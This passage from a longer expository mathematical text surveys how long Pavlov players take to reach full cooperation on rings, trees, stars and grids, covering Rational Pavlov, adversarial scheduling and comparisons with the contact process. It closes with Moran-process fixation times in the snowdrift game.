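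- For a pair, each of the two rim edges adds 1 + b and the middle edge removes 2 + c − b. The total is negative only if c is above 3b, and here 27/14 is just above 24/14.
- A game deep inside a long run removes two defectors but creates an extra run. This lowers the potential only if c is below 2, which is 28/14.

We can check a pair directly. Choosing either of its two rim edges turns it into a run of three, which has weight 69/14, so each adds 22/14. Choosing the middle edge removes the pair's weight, 47/14. The sum of these changes is 44/14 − 47/14 = −3/14. Each edge is chosen with probability 1/n, so the expected change in one step is −3/(14n).

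A run of four weighs 83/14 and touches five edges. The two rim edges each raise the potential by 1, or 28/14 together. The first and last inside edges each leave a pair, which lowers the potential by 36/14. The middle edge leaves two lone defectors, which together weigh 98/14, so it raises the potential by 15/14. The five changes sum to 28/14 − 72/14 + 15/14 = −29/14.

The same calculation for other lengths gives:

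| Run length | Weight | Sum of changes over its edges | Sum as a share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49/14 | −4/14 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 47/14 | −3/14 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 69/14 | −12/14 | 17.4% |
| 4 | 83/14 | −29/14 | 34.9% |
| 5 | 97/14 | −30/14 | 30.9% |
| 10 | 167/14 | −35/14 | 21.0% |
| 100 | 1,427/14 | −125/14 | 8.8% |

For lengths ℓ ≥ 7, the sum is −(ℓ + 25)/14, and its share of the weight falls towards 1/14, or 7.1%. Pairs have the smallest share of any length.

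Two special cases remain. If a single cooperator between two runs becomes a defector, the runs merge, but the merged run weighs less than the two runs counted separately. For example, two lone defectors that merge this way go from a combined weight of 7 to about 4.9. If everyone defects, there is no rim, and every game removes two defectors.

### From the average fall to a time

Each run's weight falls on average by at least 6.4%/n per step, and so does the total. The published bound corresponds to a weaker rate of 2/(49n), or about 4.1%/n. At that rate, the average potential after t steps is at most (1 − 2/(49n))^t times its starting value.

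That starting value is at most 7n/4, the potential of a ring where cooperators and lone defectors alternate. As long as any defector remains, the potential is at least 47/14, the weight of one pair. The probability that a defector remains after t steps is therefore at most the average potential divided by 47/14. Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), this gives

chance of not having finished ≤ (49n/94) · e^(−2t/(49n)).

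Setting the right-hand side equal to a permitted failure chance ε and solving for t gives

t = (49n/2) · ln(49n/(94ε)).

For 100 players and ε = 0.01, the bound on the ring is about 21,000 steps. On the complete graph, the time grows roughly like 1.52^n, and the estimate for 100 players was 4 · 10^19 steps. Doubling the population to 200 raises the ring's bound to about 45,000 steps, while it multiplies the time on the complete graph by more than 10^18.

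The ring could not be much faster. If everyone starts by defecting, every player has to play at least once, and random selection takes about (n/2) ln n steps to reach them all, or around 250 steps for 100 players. The true time lies between this and the upper bound, and both grow like n log n.

Proving fast absorption with a potential function means checking more states than proving slow absorption does. The proof of exponential time on the complete graph only needed one stretch of states that the population has to cross against the drift. A potential function has to fall on average in every state except the absorbing one, because the chain could otherwise get stuck around the states where it doesn't.

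### Rational Pavlov

Pavlov players have a known weakness against opponents who always defect. After mutual defection, a Pavlov player switches to cooperation, gets the sucker's payoff, switches back, and repeats this forever. Dyer and Mohanaraj propose a more cautious rule called Rational Pavlov. When two defectors meet, each independently returns to cooperation with probability p and otherwise keeps defecting. The other cases stay the same, and p = 1 is the ordinary Pavlov rule. Dyer and Mohanaraj cite experiments in which participants who played much like this, returning to cooperation after mutual defection only some of the time, did better than the others.

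Against a permanent defector, a Rational Pavlov player cooperates in a fraction p/(1 + p) of rounds, which is half for p = 1, a third for p = 0.5 and one in eleven for p = 0.1. A lower p protects the player better, but on a ring it also removes fewer defectors. A meeting between two defectors now removes both with probability p², one with probability 2p(1 − p) and neither with probability (1 − p)².

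Dyer and Mohanaraj prove three results for a ring:

| Value of p | Result |
|---|---|
| at least 0.870 | full cooperation in O(n log n) steps |
| small enough, but above 0 | exponential time to full cooperation from all-defect |
| 0 | defection takes over in about n²/2 steps from a single defector |

In the last and simplest case, p = 0, defectors never return to cooperation. A single run of defectors grows by one whenever one of the two edges joining it to cooperators is chosen. Each new defector takes n/2 steps on average, for an average total of n(n − 1)/2, or 4,950 steps for 100 players.

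If p is above 0, all-cooperate is again the only absorbing state, and the population is certain to reach it eventually. So p = 0 and p = 0.001 lead to opposite outcomes in the long run, but a large ring that starts with a single defector would look much the same in both cases for a very long time.

### The proof for high p

For high p, Dyer and Mohanaraj again give each run of defectors a weight that depends on its length. A lone defector gets weight 1, and each longer run in turn gets the largest weight for which the potential does not rise on average. (The actual proof requires a slight fall, which changes the weights very little.) Under this rule, a pair gets weight 1 and a run of three gets weight 1 + p²/2. A run of three must weigh less when p is smaller, because pairs disappear less often and so offset less growth.

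Merging adds the further condition that two runs must together weigh at least as much as one run of their combined length. This holds if the weight per defector never rises with length. When p is at least 0.870, the weight per defector under the recipe falls until the run reaches some length no greater than 8, then starts to rise. From there on, Dyer and Mohanaraj stop following the recipe and make the weight of longer runs proportional to their length. They check that all the conditions still hold. The time bound follows as before, though they do not work out its constant.

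The recipe fails at lower values of p. With p = 0.5, runs of one to five get weights of 1, 1, 1.125, 0.97 and 0.28, and a run of six would need a negative weight. Dyer and Mohanaraj had first searched for weights by linear programming, a standard method for problems with many linear conditions, and got the same results. So 0.870 is probably about the lowest p for which potentials of this kind work, but this is little evidence of where the process itself becomes slow.

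### The proof for low p

For small p, Dyer and Mohanaraj follow runs of cooperators instead, starting from all-defect. A run loses a player whenever one of its rim edges is chosen. It can grow only if the two defectors just beyond the rim meet and the nearer one returns to cooperation, which happens roughly p times as often as a loss. Long runs of cooperators should therefore be very rare.

To make this precise, they bound the probability that a run of ℓ cooperators starts at a given place, and write equations for how these bounds change over time. For small p, the bound settles near p for a single cooperator and near 1.5p² for a pair. All longer runs together contribute less than any fixed multiple of p² once p is small enough. Two runs can also merge when the two defectors between them play each other and both return to cooperation, so the equation for each length contains products of the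 bounds for shorter lengths.

A generating function combines the bounds for all lengths into one sum, with the bound for length ℓ multiplied by x^ℓ. If this sum is finite for some x above 1, the bounds must shrink exponentially with length. Dyer and Mohanaraj argue that it is finite for x = 1 + p³, so the probability of a run of length ℓ is at most a constant times (1 + p³)^(−ℓ).

Before everyone can cooperate, a run of at least n/4 cooperators has to form somewhere. There are n places where it could start, so the probability that it forms within T steps is at most a constant times

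T · n · (1 + p³)^(−n/4).

This stays tiny unless T is exponentially large. The proof gives no explicit threshold for p, since it keeps only terms up to p² and requires p to be small enough that the remaining terms don't matter. It also assumes more than e^(1/p) players. The proof does not establish that p = 0.1 is small enough, but if it were, the result would require over 22,000 players and guarantee growth by a factor of only about 1.00025 per player.

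Two steps in this argument look less secure than the proof for high p. First, the products in the equations assume that the runs on either side of a player are independent, given that the player defects now. They may not be, because the player may have cooperated earlier and passed an influence from one side to the other. Second, the expansions treat p times the elapsed time, in units of n steps, as small, but the conclusion has to hold for exponentially long times.

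The result itself is still very plausible, because for small p, defection on a ring behaves much like an infection that spreads to neighbours far faster than its carriers recover. In standard models, such an infection on a ring of n sites persists for a time exponential in n.

### Between the two proofs

The proofs leave out a wide range of p, which Dyer and Mohanaraj simulated. They started with every player defecting, ran each case 100 times and stopped any run that had not finished after 43 million steps. Cooperation took hold fairly quickly for p above 0.6. The time rose steeply as p fell from 0.6 to 0.5, and at low p it became too long to measure reliably.

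At low p, the share of cooperators when the simulation stopped was close to p. When nearly everyone defects, each game produces 2p cooperators on average. A lone cooperator has two edges, and a game on either one turns it back into a defector. If a fraction c of players cooperate, each game therefore removes about 2c cooperators on average. Gains and losses balance at c = p, which explains the observed share, and this mixture is metastable.

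Dyer and Mohanaraj interpret the steep rise as a sharp phase transition, an abrupt change from fast to exponentially slow absorption at some critical p. The simulations support this but, like Kittock's, do not distinguish exponential growth from growth as a high power of n. Dyer and Mohanaraj left the proof open, and none seems to have appeared since.

Dyer and Mohanaraj also studied a variant in which the two defectors return together with probability p and otherwise both keep defecting. For this variant, the proof of fast cooperation works from p = 0.699, and the apparent transition lies between 0.3 and 0.4. They describe the variant as more forgiving, but for the same p, both rules turn 2p defectors into cooperators on average when two defectors meet. The rules differ in how often both defectors return, which matters on a ring because a lone defector cannot disappear by itself. Under the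 independent rule, both return with probability p², which is between 0.25 and 0.36 at that rule's apparent transition. In both variants, then, fast cooperation seems to require roughly a one-in-three chance that two defectors who meet both return.

Dyer and Mohanaraj conclude that players can safely choose p = 0.870 to reduce their exposure to permanent defectors. The reduction is small, since such a player still cooperates in 46.5% of rounds against a permanent defector, compared with 50% under the ordinary Pavlov rule. If the simulations are right and p = 0.6 is also fast, the figure drops to 37.5%.

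### When the order of play is not random

The ring theorem assumes that the edge at each step is chosen at random. *Adversarial Scheduling in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Istrate, Marathe and Ravi, 2008) examines what happens to ordinary Pavlov players if an adversary, called a scheduler, decides who plays.

A scheduler that chooses both players can block cooperation forever not only on the complete graph but on most networks, including every ring of four or more players. It can do so even if it has to fix an order of the edges in advance and repeat it, so that every edge gets exactly one turn per round. For example, take four players in a ring and let the edges come up in order around it: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–1. If players 2 and 3 defect at the start, the moves (C for cooperate, D for defect) at the end of each round are:

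| Round | Moves of players 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| start | C D D C |
| 1 | D C C D |
| 2 | D D C D |
| 3 | D C D D |
| 4 | C C D C |
| 5 | D D D D |
| 6 | C D C C |
| 7 | C D D C |

After seven rounds, or 28 games, the players are back where they started, and the cycle repeats without end.

This works because two players who have just met always end up with the same move. Full cooperation requires the last two defectors to meet. In this order, each game shares one player with the game before it. If that player is defecting, their previous opponent is too, so whenever two defectors meet there is always a third, and full cooperation is never reached.

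Such blocking does not work on every network. Istrate and colleagues simulated six players in a line under all 720 fixed orders of the edges, and every order led to full cooperation.

The outcome also changes if the scheduler picks only one of the two players and that player then picks a random neighbour. With a fixed order in which each player gets one turn per round, the population reaches full cooperation with probability 1 on every network where each player has at least one neighbour. On a ring with an even number of players, this holds even if the scheduler adapts to the players' moves, as long as there is a limit on how long it can keep any player waiting. This is because the players can be divided into neighbouring pairs. If every player who gets a turn chooses the other member of the pair, two games are enough to make each pair cooperate. These choices have a positive probability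 whatever the scheduler does, so they eventually occur. In some smaller networks, such as a triangle, an adaptive scheduler can still prevent cooperation.

The argument gives only a weak, exponential upper bound on the time, because each player chooses the right neighbour with probability 1/2 and a lucky round for n players therefore has probability at most 2^(−n). The n log n proof does not apply here, because the potential falls only on average over random edges. Individual games can raise it, and a scheduler might choose those games more often.

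In simulations with fixed orders, Istrate and colleagues found no sign of exponential time. When the players on a ring took their turns in order, they reached full cooperation after an average of 6.4 rounds with 16 players, 10.5 with 64, 16.1 with 256 and 20.3 with 1,024. The number of rounds rises by about four to six each time the population quadruples, as expected if the number of games grows as n log n, since each round has n games. The other orders they tried gave similar figures. They left a proof as an open problem.

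### Players who learn gradually

Ordinary Pavlov players switch moves after one bad payoff. David and Vivian Kraines studied a family of more gradual learners, who cooperate with probability k/ℓ, where k is a whole number from 0 to ℓ. A good payoff raises a player's probability of repeating its last move by 1/ℓ, and a bad payoff lowers it by the same amount. With ℓ = 1, this is the ordinary Pavlov rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the Kraineses thought that version well deserved the name "simpleton", which earlier game theorists had given it.

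Dyer and Mohanaraj note that these players, who learn gradually, take time exponential in ℓ to learn to cooperate. Since ℓ is the number of levels, even two players can be slow.

The reason is again a stretch of states where the drift is in the wrong direction. Both players become more likely to cooperate after making the same move and less likely after making different moves. Mutual cooperation gives a good payoff, which encourages cooperation, and mutual defection gives a bad payoff, which discourages defection. Away from the ends of the scale, the two levels therefore move together and the gap between them stays the same. When the players cooperate with probabilities x and y, the drift is (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y) levels per game, which is negative whenever one player is above 1/2 and the other below.

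Suppose one player is 40 percentage points ahead of the other. Their levels then settle around 50% and 10%, where the drift is zero. They can escape either by climbing to 90% and 50%, a distance of 0.4ℓ levels, or by falling to the bottom of the scale, where the gap can narrow. Both routes go against the drift and cover a fixed share of the ℓ levels, so the time is exponential in ℓ. If both players start at the same level, the drift never points away from cooperation and this obstacle does not arise.

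Quick learning is not always an advantage, though. In *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, Kraines and Kraines (1995) let learners of different speeds compete, with occasional errors in play. Slower learners could not invade an established population, and much faster ones failed because they overreacted. The ordinary Pavlov rule, the fastest of all, often did poorly. Only learners slightly faster than the established population gained ground, so a population could become quick to learn only through many small increases in speed.

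## The same players on trees and well-connected networks

Pavlov players need exponential time to reach full cooperation on the complete graph, where each player has n − 1 possible opponents, but only about n log n steps on the ring, where each has two. In 2007, Mossel and Roch published two theorems on how a network's connections affect this time. The first shows that cooperation takes exponential time whenever all groups of players within a suitable range of sizes have enough edges to outsiders. The second shows that having few connections does not guarantee fast cooperation, because it can also take exponential time on a tree, which has the fewest edges possible for a connected network with the same number of players.

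### Edges that leave a group

In any network, let b be the number of edges that join a defector to a cooperator, and i the number that join two defectors. A game on one of the b edges adds a defector, and a game on one of the i edges removes two. Since every edge is equally likely to be chosen, the number of defectors rises on average exactly when b is greater than 2i.

Mossel and Roch express this as a property of the network. The expansion of a group is the number of edges leaving it divided by the sum of its members' degrees, where a player's degree is their number of edges. The sum counts each inside edge twice, so the expansion is b/(b + 2i), which exceeds 1/2 exactly when b is greater than 2i.

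The theorem applies when every group of between α and β players has an expansion above 1/2 + ε, for some fixed ε > 0. Reaching full cooperation then takes, with high probability, at least a constant times a^(β − α) steps, where a > 1 depends only on ε. If α and β are fixed fractions of n, this time is exponential in n. The condition has to cover every group because nobody knows in advance which players will be defecting when the number of defectors falls to that range.

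For the proof, ignore all games between two cooperators. They change nothing, and leaving them out can only make the process faster, so a lower bound for the faster process also holds for the real one. Let N be the number of defectors. While N is between α and β, it rises by 1 with some probability p above 2/3 and otherwise falls by 2. Mossel and Roch follow the quantity a^(n − N), which gets larger as cooperation spreads. One change multiplies it on average by

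p/a + (1 − p)a².

This factor equals 1 at a = 1, and its slope there, 2 − 3p, is negative because p is above 2/3. The factor is therefore below 1 when a is slightly above 1, so a^(n − N) falls on average. This makes it a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average.

The rest of the proof uses the interval-crossing argument from the complete graph. A successful attempt multiplies the quantity by about a^(β − α), and the quantity's average cannot rise, so at most about a fraction a^−(β − α) of attempts succeed. A lower bound on the expansion is enough here, whereas the argument for the complete graph used the exact chances of moving up and down.

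### Which networks satisfy the condition

On the complete graph, each of k defectors has n − 1 edges, and n − k of them lead to cooperators. The group's expansion is therefore (n − k)/(n − 1), which exceeds 1/2 for every group smaller than about half the population.

A convenient range is up to n/4 defectors, where at least six out of seven changes add a defector. With a = 2, the average factor is at most 6/7 · 1/2 + 1/7 · 4 = 1, so the chance that an attempt starting from n/4 defectors ends in full cooperation is at most about 2^(−n/4), or one in 33 million for 100 players. The resulting bound on the time grows like 1.19^n, compared with 1.52^n for the large-deviations estimate.

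The ring fails the condition because a run of ℓ defectors has two edges leaving it and a degree sum of 2ℓ. Its expansion is therefore 1/ℓ, which is not above 1/2 when ℓ ≥ 2.

Mossel and Roch give random regular graphs as an example of networks that satisfy the condition. In these graphs, every player has the same number d of edges, and the edges are otherwise random. They do not say which d they mean, but this can be worked out from the condition. On a regular graph, the expansion of a group is 1 − a/d, where a is the average number of neighbours its members have inside the group. The condition therefore requires a to stay below d/2 by some fixed margin.

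A connected group of k players has at least k − 1 inside edges, so its members have an average of at least 2 − 2/k neighbours inside. For d = 3, that is too many once the group has more than four members. For d = 4, the group's expansion is at most 1/2 + 1/(2k), so it cannot stay above 1/2 by a fixed margin as k grows. For d ≥ 5, the condition holds with high probability on a random regular graph. Short cycles are rare in such a graph, so a group that makes up a small enough share of the population has barely more inside edges than members. Its expansion is then at least about 1 − 2/d, which is 0.6 for d = 5 and 0.8 for d = 10.

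Random regular graphs with d = 3 or 4 may still be slow, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Why a star is slow

Trees fail the condition about as badly as a connected network can. *Exponential extinction time of the contact process on finite graphs* (Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues, 2012) proves that any tree on n vertices with degrees of at most d has an edge whose removal leaves two pieces of at least about n/d vertices each. If the defectors fill one of these pieces, only one edge connects them to the rest of the tree.

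Even so, four players are enough to show that the number of edges is a poor guide. Solving the first-step equations for a start from all-defect gives these expected times:

| Network | Edges | Expected steps to full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 9.4 |
| Ring | 4 | 10 |
| Complete graph | 6 | 17 |
| Star | 3 | 22.75 |

In the star, one player (the hub) can meet each of the other three (the leaves), who can meet only the hub. The star has as few edges as the line, and absorption takes longer on it than on the complete graph.

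Suppose the hub and k of the leaves defect in a star with d leaves. The hub's next opponent is a cooperating leaf with probability (d − k)/d, and that leaf then becomes a defector. With probability k/d the opponent is a defecting leaf, and both players switch to cooperation. The hub defects again once it plays one of the remaining defecting leaves, and that leaf keeps defecting. If we leave out the games the hub plays while cooperating, k therefore rises by one with probability (d − k)/d and falls by one with probability k/d.

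These are the transition probabilities of the Ehrenfest urn. Starting with a defecting hub and one defecting leaf, the star takes 2^d − 1 such games on average to reach full cooperation.

Two defecting leaves can never play each other, so the hub has to remove them one at a time. Each time it does, another defecting leaf turns the hub back into a defector. A defecting hub also turns every cooperating leaf it plays into a defector.

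### From one star to a long chain

A single large star already shows that absorption can be slow on a tree, but its hub has degree n − 1. Mossel and Roch prove that absorption can take exponential time even when the maximum degree is fixed. Their tree is a caterpillar, a chain of hubs with leaves attached. Each hub has d edges, however long the chain is. Hubs inside the chain connect to two neighbouring hubs and d − 2 leaves, while the hubs at the two ends connect to one neighbouring hub and d − 1 leaves. With h hubs, there are h(d − 1) + 2 players.

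For defection to last for a time exponential in h, it has to spread back into stars that have got rid of it. The slowness of single stars is not enough, because if the stars did not affect one another and each took an average time K to reach full cooperation, they would all finish within roughly K log h, where K depends on d but not on the length of the chain.

Mossel and Roch count a star as defecting if about a quarter or more of the hub's neighbours are defecting leaves. They compare how long a star stays defecting with how long it takes to spread defection. They measure time so that each edge gets one game per unit of time on average.

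The proof makes no assumption about what the neighbouring hubs do. As long as fewer than about d/3 of a star's leaves defect, each change in the number of defecting leaves is an increase with probability at least 2/3, as in the walk with the favourable coin. The probability that a star with about d/3 defecting leaves falls to d/4 before recovering is therefore at most 2^(−d/12). Over d^6 units of time, the chance of losing a defecting star is at most 2^(−d/30).

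A defecting star can spread defection to the star two places along the chain. It takes at most six suitable games in a row to give that star three defecting leaves, and the chance of this is at least 1/d^6. From there, the star has at least about a one in three chance of reaching d/3 defecting leaves. Mossel and Roch use 1/d^10 as a safe lower bound on the probability that the whole sequence happens within one window.

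Defection is therefore unlikely to spread in a single window. Over d^100 windows, it almost certainly does, while for large enough d the original star is still very unlikely to have been lost.

The proof uses stars two places apart because neighbouring stars share the edge between their hubs. Mossel and Roch group the stars in threes and call a triplet defecting if at least one of its two outer stars is defecting. If a triplet is defecting, both its outer stars are very likely to be defecting after d^100 windows. Mossel and Roch then regroup the stars so that these two belong to different triplets. With eleven stars, for example, the triplets are 3–4–5 and 7–8–9 at one time and 1–2–3, 5–6–7 and 9–10–11 at the next. Defection thus spreads from a triplet to the triplets on either side.

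### Oriented percolation

The rest of the proof compares the chain of stars with a simpler random process called oriented percolation. Water starts at every point in the bottom row of a tall grid. Each point has two arrows, leading to the nearest points on the left and right in the row above. Each arrow is open with probability p, independently of the others, and water flows only along open arrows. The question is how many rows the water climbs before a row is completely dry.

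In the comparison, each row represents a moment in time, each point represents a triplet of stars, and water represents defection. The proof couples the two processes so that every wet point corresponds to a defecting triplet. Defectors therefore remain as long as any point is wet. Each arrow is open with probability 1 − 2^(−d/100), which is close to 1 for large d.

The water can stop only if an unbroken barrier runs from one side of the grid to the other. If the grid is w points wide, such a barrier has at least w − 1 steps. There are at most 3^L possible barriers of length L between two given points on the sides, because each step can go in at most three directions without turning back. At least half of the steps cross an arrow that has to be closed, so the chance of a particular barrier is at most (1 − p)^(L/2). The expected number of barriers of length L between the two points is therefore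 at most

(3√(1 − p))^L,

which shrinks exponentially with L if fewer than one arrow in nine is closed.

For example, suppose the grid is 51 points wide and one arrow in 900 is closed. Then each additional step makes a barrier ten times less likely, and the chance of a barrier between two given points is about 10^(−50). In a grid with 10^20 rows, there are 10^40 pairs of points where a barrier could start and end, so the chance that any barrier exists is about 10^(−10).

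For the caterpillar, the count shows that defection survives for at least 2^(dh/2000) rows, except with probability at most 2^(−dh/1000). Since dh is approximately the number of players, this lower bound grows by a factor of about 1.00035 per player.

### How large the degree has to be

The proof works only if stars stay in defection for much longer than they take to spread it. The holding time grows exponentially with d and the spreading time grows as a power of d, so the condition holds once d is large enough, but the powers in the proof are very large. Over d^100 windows, the bound on the chance of losing a star in a triplet is 2d^100 · 2^(−d/30), which is below 1 only when d is greater than about 46,500. Mossel and Roch require only that d be a sufficiently large constant and did not try to find the smallest one. The star calculation suggests that far fewer leaves would be enough, but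 it does not prove that caterpillars with d = 5 or d = 10 are slow.

The proof also depends on the leaves, which make up all but two of a hub's neighbours. A leaf plays only its hub, so nothing else in the network can change it. In a tree where every player above the bottom level has d neighbours, most hubs away from the bottom have no leaves. Their neighbours play many others, so the comparison with the favourable coin no longer follows.

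This leads to one of the two questions at the end of Mossel and Roch's paper. Is there a constant d such that cooperation is exponentially slow on every large tree whose non-leaf players all have at least d neighbours?

### Defection as an infection

Mossel and Roch remark that their process seems to behave very much like the contact process, a standard model of infection in which each infected individual recovers at rate 1 and each edge between an infected and a healthy individual transmits the infection at rate λ. The infection is certain to die out on a finite network. On a line of n individuals, this takes a time of order log n if λ is below a critical value and a time exponential in n if λ is above it.

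Defection also spreads along single edges, but defectors do not recover on their own. Two of them have to meet, and then both recover.

Mathematicians know much more about the contact process on trees. Mountford and colleagues prove that, if λ is above the critical value for the line, the infection lasts for a time exponential in n on every tree whose degrees stay below a fixed bound. Schapira and Valesin (2015), in *Extinction time for the contact process on general graphs*, drop the bound on degrees and show that on every connected network the time grows faster than exp(n/(log n)^κ), for any κ above 1.

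These theorems cover infections that already last exponentially long on a line, whereas defection in the Pavlov case disappears quickly from a ring. Another result by Mountford and colleagues is closer to the Pavlov case. It concerns random networks whose degrees follow a power law, so that a few individuals have very many contacts. There the infection lasts exponentially long for any λ above 0. An individual with enough contacts keeps the infection going among its neighbours until the infection reaches another such individual, much as happens with defection on the caterpillar. This makes it plausible that the answer to Mossel and Roch's question about trees is yes.

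The proofs for the contact process do not apply directly to the Pavlov process, because they use a property called attractiveness. In the contact process, infecting more individuals at the start, or adding edges, never shortens the infection, so it is enough to find one part of a network where the infection lasts. The Pavlov process lacks this property, because an additional defector can help cooperation. A lone defector cannot disappear in the next game, but if a neighbour also defects, a game between the two can restore full cooperation.

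The same difficulty arises in related processes. Birkner, Callegaro and colleagues (2023), in *Survival and complete convergence for a branching annihilating random walk*, study particles that scatter offspring over nearby sites, where any particles that land on the same site destroy one another. For a fixed range of scattering, the population dies out if particles have too few offspring or too many. Birkner and colleagues prove that for any average above one offspring, the population can survive if the range is large enough. Their proof, like Mossel and Roch's, relies on a parameter being large. *Balanced two-type annihilation* (2024) notes that processes in which particles destroy each other are harder to analyse than those in which they merge, because merging allows methods based on monotonicity and duality.

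The Pavlov process does have a form of duality. Istrate and colleagues write cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, so that after a game both players have the sum of their old values modulo 2. Such sums can be traced backwards through the games, and the backward process follows the same rule. As a result, two probabilities are equal after any number of games:

- the probability that a given player defects, if everyone defected at the start
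- the probability that the number of defectors is odd, if only that player defected at the start

On a large complete graph, a lone defector nearly always starts a lasting spread of defection, after which the number of defectors is odd about half the time. This agrees with the even split between cooperators and defectors on this graph. The identity holds on every network but, unlike attractiveness, cannot be used to compare networks.

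### Which networks are fast

In their other open question, Mossel and Roch ask what would be a good criterion for fast cooperation, and whether the line and its close variants are the only networks where cooperation is fast. No proof seems to have settled either question since, but simulations by physicists give a fairly clear indication for regular grids.

Dickman and Dickman (2010), in *Phase diagram and critical behavior of the pair annihilation model*, simulate particles that can create a new particle on an empty neighbouring site, while two neighbouring particles can annihilate each other. If the particles do not otherwise move, these are the same two changes as in the Pavlov process, with particles as defectors. A parameter called the creation rate compares attempts at creation with attempts at annihilation. Either member of a pair can trigger its annihilation, so equal chances for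 every edge, as in the Pavlov process, correspond to a creation rate of 2. On an infinite grid, particles can persist only above a critical rate:

| Grid | Critical creation rate | Defection under the Pavlov rule (rate 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 5.368 | dies out |
| Square grid | 1.0156 | persists |
| Cubic grid | 0.475 | persists |

Fiore and de Oliveira (2008), in *Creation-annihilation processes in the ensemble of constant particle number*, find the same threshold for the line with a different method that keeps the number of particles fixed. They give it as a ratio of annihilation to creation of 0.186, the reciprocal of 5.37.

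Defection would persist on the line only if it spread about 2.7 times as fast as it does, relative to the rate at which pairs of defectors recover. On the square grid, it would persist even at little more than half its actual speed. If finite grids behave as they do in the contact process, reaching cooperation on a square grid takes time exponential in the number of players, although each player has only four neighbours. The expansion theorem does not cover this case, because a large square block of defectors has few edges leaving it relative to its size.

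The threshold for the line is also relevant to Dyer and Mohanaraj's variant, in which two defectors return to cooperation together with probability p. This multiplies the annihilation rate by p, so the creation rate becomes 2/p. It reaches the threshold of 5.368 at p ≈ 0.373, within the range where cooperation changed from fast to slow in their simulations on the ring. This agreement is good evidence for the sharp transition they suspected but did not prove.

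Dickman and Dickman also find that, close to the threshold, the particles follow the same statistical laws as oriented percolation, which physicists call directed percolation. The comparison with oriented percolation, which Mossel and Roch could prove only for very large d, therefore seems to describe how defection spreads even on a line, where each player has two neighbours.

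## The snowdrift game: a long-lived mixture of cooperators and defectors

Pavlov players react only to their own last payoff. In most models of evolution, moves spread by copying instead, and players who earn more have more offspring or imitators. All-cooperate and all-defect are then both absorbing. In the snowdrift game, a large population takes extremely long to reach either state, because each move earns more than the other when it is rare.

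Suppose getting home is worth 1 and clearing the snow takes effort 0.5. Two cooperators then get 0.75 each, and two defectors get 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0.5 and the defector gets 1. If a fraction x of a large population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.5 + 0.25x on average and defectors earn x. A rare defector therefore earns nearly 1 while the cooperators earn about 0.75, and a rare cooperator earns about 0.5 while the defectors earn almost nothing. Cooperating and defecting earn the same when two thirds of the players cooperate.

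The share of cooperators therefore drifts towards two thirds, whether it starts above or below. The mixture would last forever in an infinite population, but in a finite one, chance eventually overcomes this drift and leaves only cooperators or only defectors.

### The exact fixation time

In the Moran process, a copy of an individual chosen in proportion to fitness replaces a random one. Call the two types A and B, let k be the number of As among N individuals, and let fitness be the average payoff against everyone else. The chances of losing and gaining an A are then in the ratio of B's fitness to A's, and Antal and Scheuring multiply these ratios together:

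q(k) = (ratio at 1) × (ratio at 2) × … × (ratio at k), with q(0) = 1.

(From here on, q(k) means this product and no longer the chance of a downward step.) The product falls while A is fitter and rises once B is fitter. In a game where the rarer type does better, it therefore has a valley with its lowest point at the mixture.

The fixation time is the average number of steps that the type of a single newcomer needs to take over the population, counting only the runs in which it does. Let p(k) be the chance of gaining an A. Let L(k) be the sum q(0) + … + q(k − 1) and U(k) the sum q(k) + … + q(N − 1). Antal and Scheuring's exact formula is the sum, over k from 1 to N − 1, of

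L(k) · U(k) / ( p(k) · q(k) · [L(k) + U(k)] ).

Each term is the average number of steps that the population spends with exactly k As during such a run. Because q(k) is in the denominator, the population spends most of its time where q(k) is small, near the mixture.

For example, in a symmetric relative of the snowdrift game, both types earn 1 against their own type and 2 against the other, and the mixture is an even split. In a population of four, a single A earns 6 in total against the three Bs, and each B earns 4, so the ratio of B's payoff to A's is 2/3. With two of each, everyone earns 5 and the ratio is 1. With three As, the ratio is 3/2. The products q(0) to q(3) are then 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1. The chances of gaining an A are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/6 for k = 1, 2 and 3. The three terms are 4.2, 5 and 4.2, so the fixation time is 13.4 steps, compared with N(N − 1) = 12 if the types were always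 equally fit.

The formula gives the same mean fixation time for both types in every game, even if one type takes over far more often. Antal and Scheuring explain this by running each path backwards. A path from one A to all A, walked in reverse, is a path from one B to all B with the same number of steps. The probabilities of the two paths differ by a factor that is the same for every path, so it cancels in the average over successful runs. The whole distribution of fixation times is therefore the same for both types.

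### How the time grows with the population

In a large population of the example game, the ratio at a fraction x of As is (1 + x)/(2 − x). The logarithm of q(k) is close to N times the integral of ln[(1 + x)/(2 − x)] from x = 0 to x = k/N. At the even split, the integral is ln(27/32), or about −0.17, so q is about (27/32)^N. The fixation time therefore grows like (32/27)^N, or e^(0.17N), apart from a factor proportional to √N. The exponential factor is about 2.4 · 10^7 for 100 individuals and about 10^74 for 1,000.

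The exact formula gives these fixation times:

| Population | Types always equally fit | Payoffs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 139 |
| 20 | 380 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 2,450 | about 260,000 |
| 100 | 9,900 | about 1.7 billion |

When the mixture is not an even split, one end (all-cooperate or all-defect) is easier to reach than the other, and the easier end determines how fast the absorption time grows with the number of players, N. In the snowdrift example with effort 0.5, if fitness equals payoff, the easier end is all-cooperate and the absorption time grows like e^(0.052N). This exponential factor is about 180 for 100 players and 4 · 10^22 for 1,000.

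Antal and Scheuring worked out how the fixation time grows for every game between two types:

| Game | Fixation time for large N |
|---|---|
| One type is fitter at every mixture | N ln N |
| Each type is fitter when common (as in the stag hunt) | N ln N |
| Both types are always equally fit | N² |
| The types earn the same against one type but not against the other | N^(3/2) |
| Each type is fitter when rare (as in the snowdrift game) | exponential in N, times √N |

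The stag hunt is one of the fast games, even though a newcomer's type has to spread against the drift until it is common. It almost never does so, but the fixation time is measured only over the runs in which it does, and those are quick. Most of the N ln N time comes from the beginning and end of a run, when one type is so rare that few steps change the population's makeup.

The table describes the limit of large N, and the exponential growth can begin only once N is already large. Antal and Scheuring give an example in which A players earn a against A and 4 against B, while B players earn 3 against A and 1 against B. The two types coexist for any a below 3. For a just under 3, however, small populations reach fixation even faster than in a game without fitness differences.

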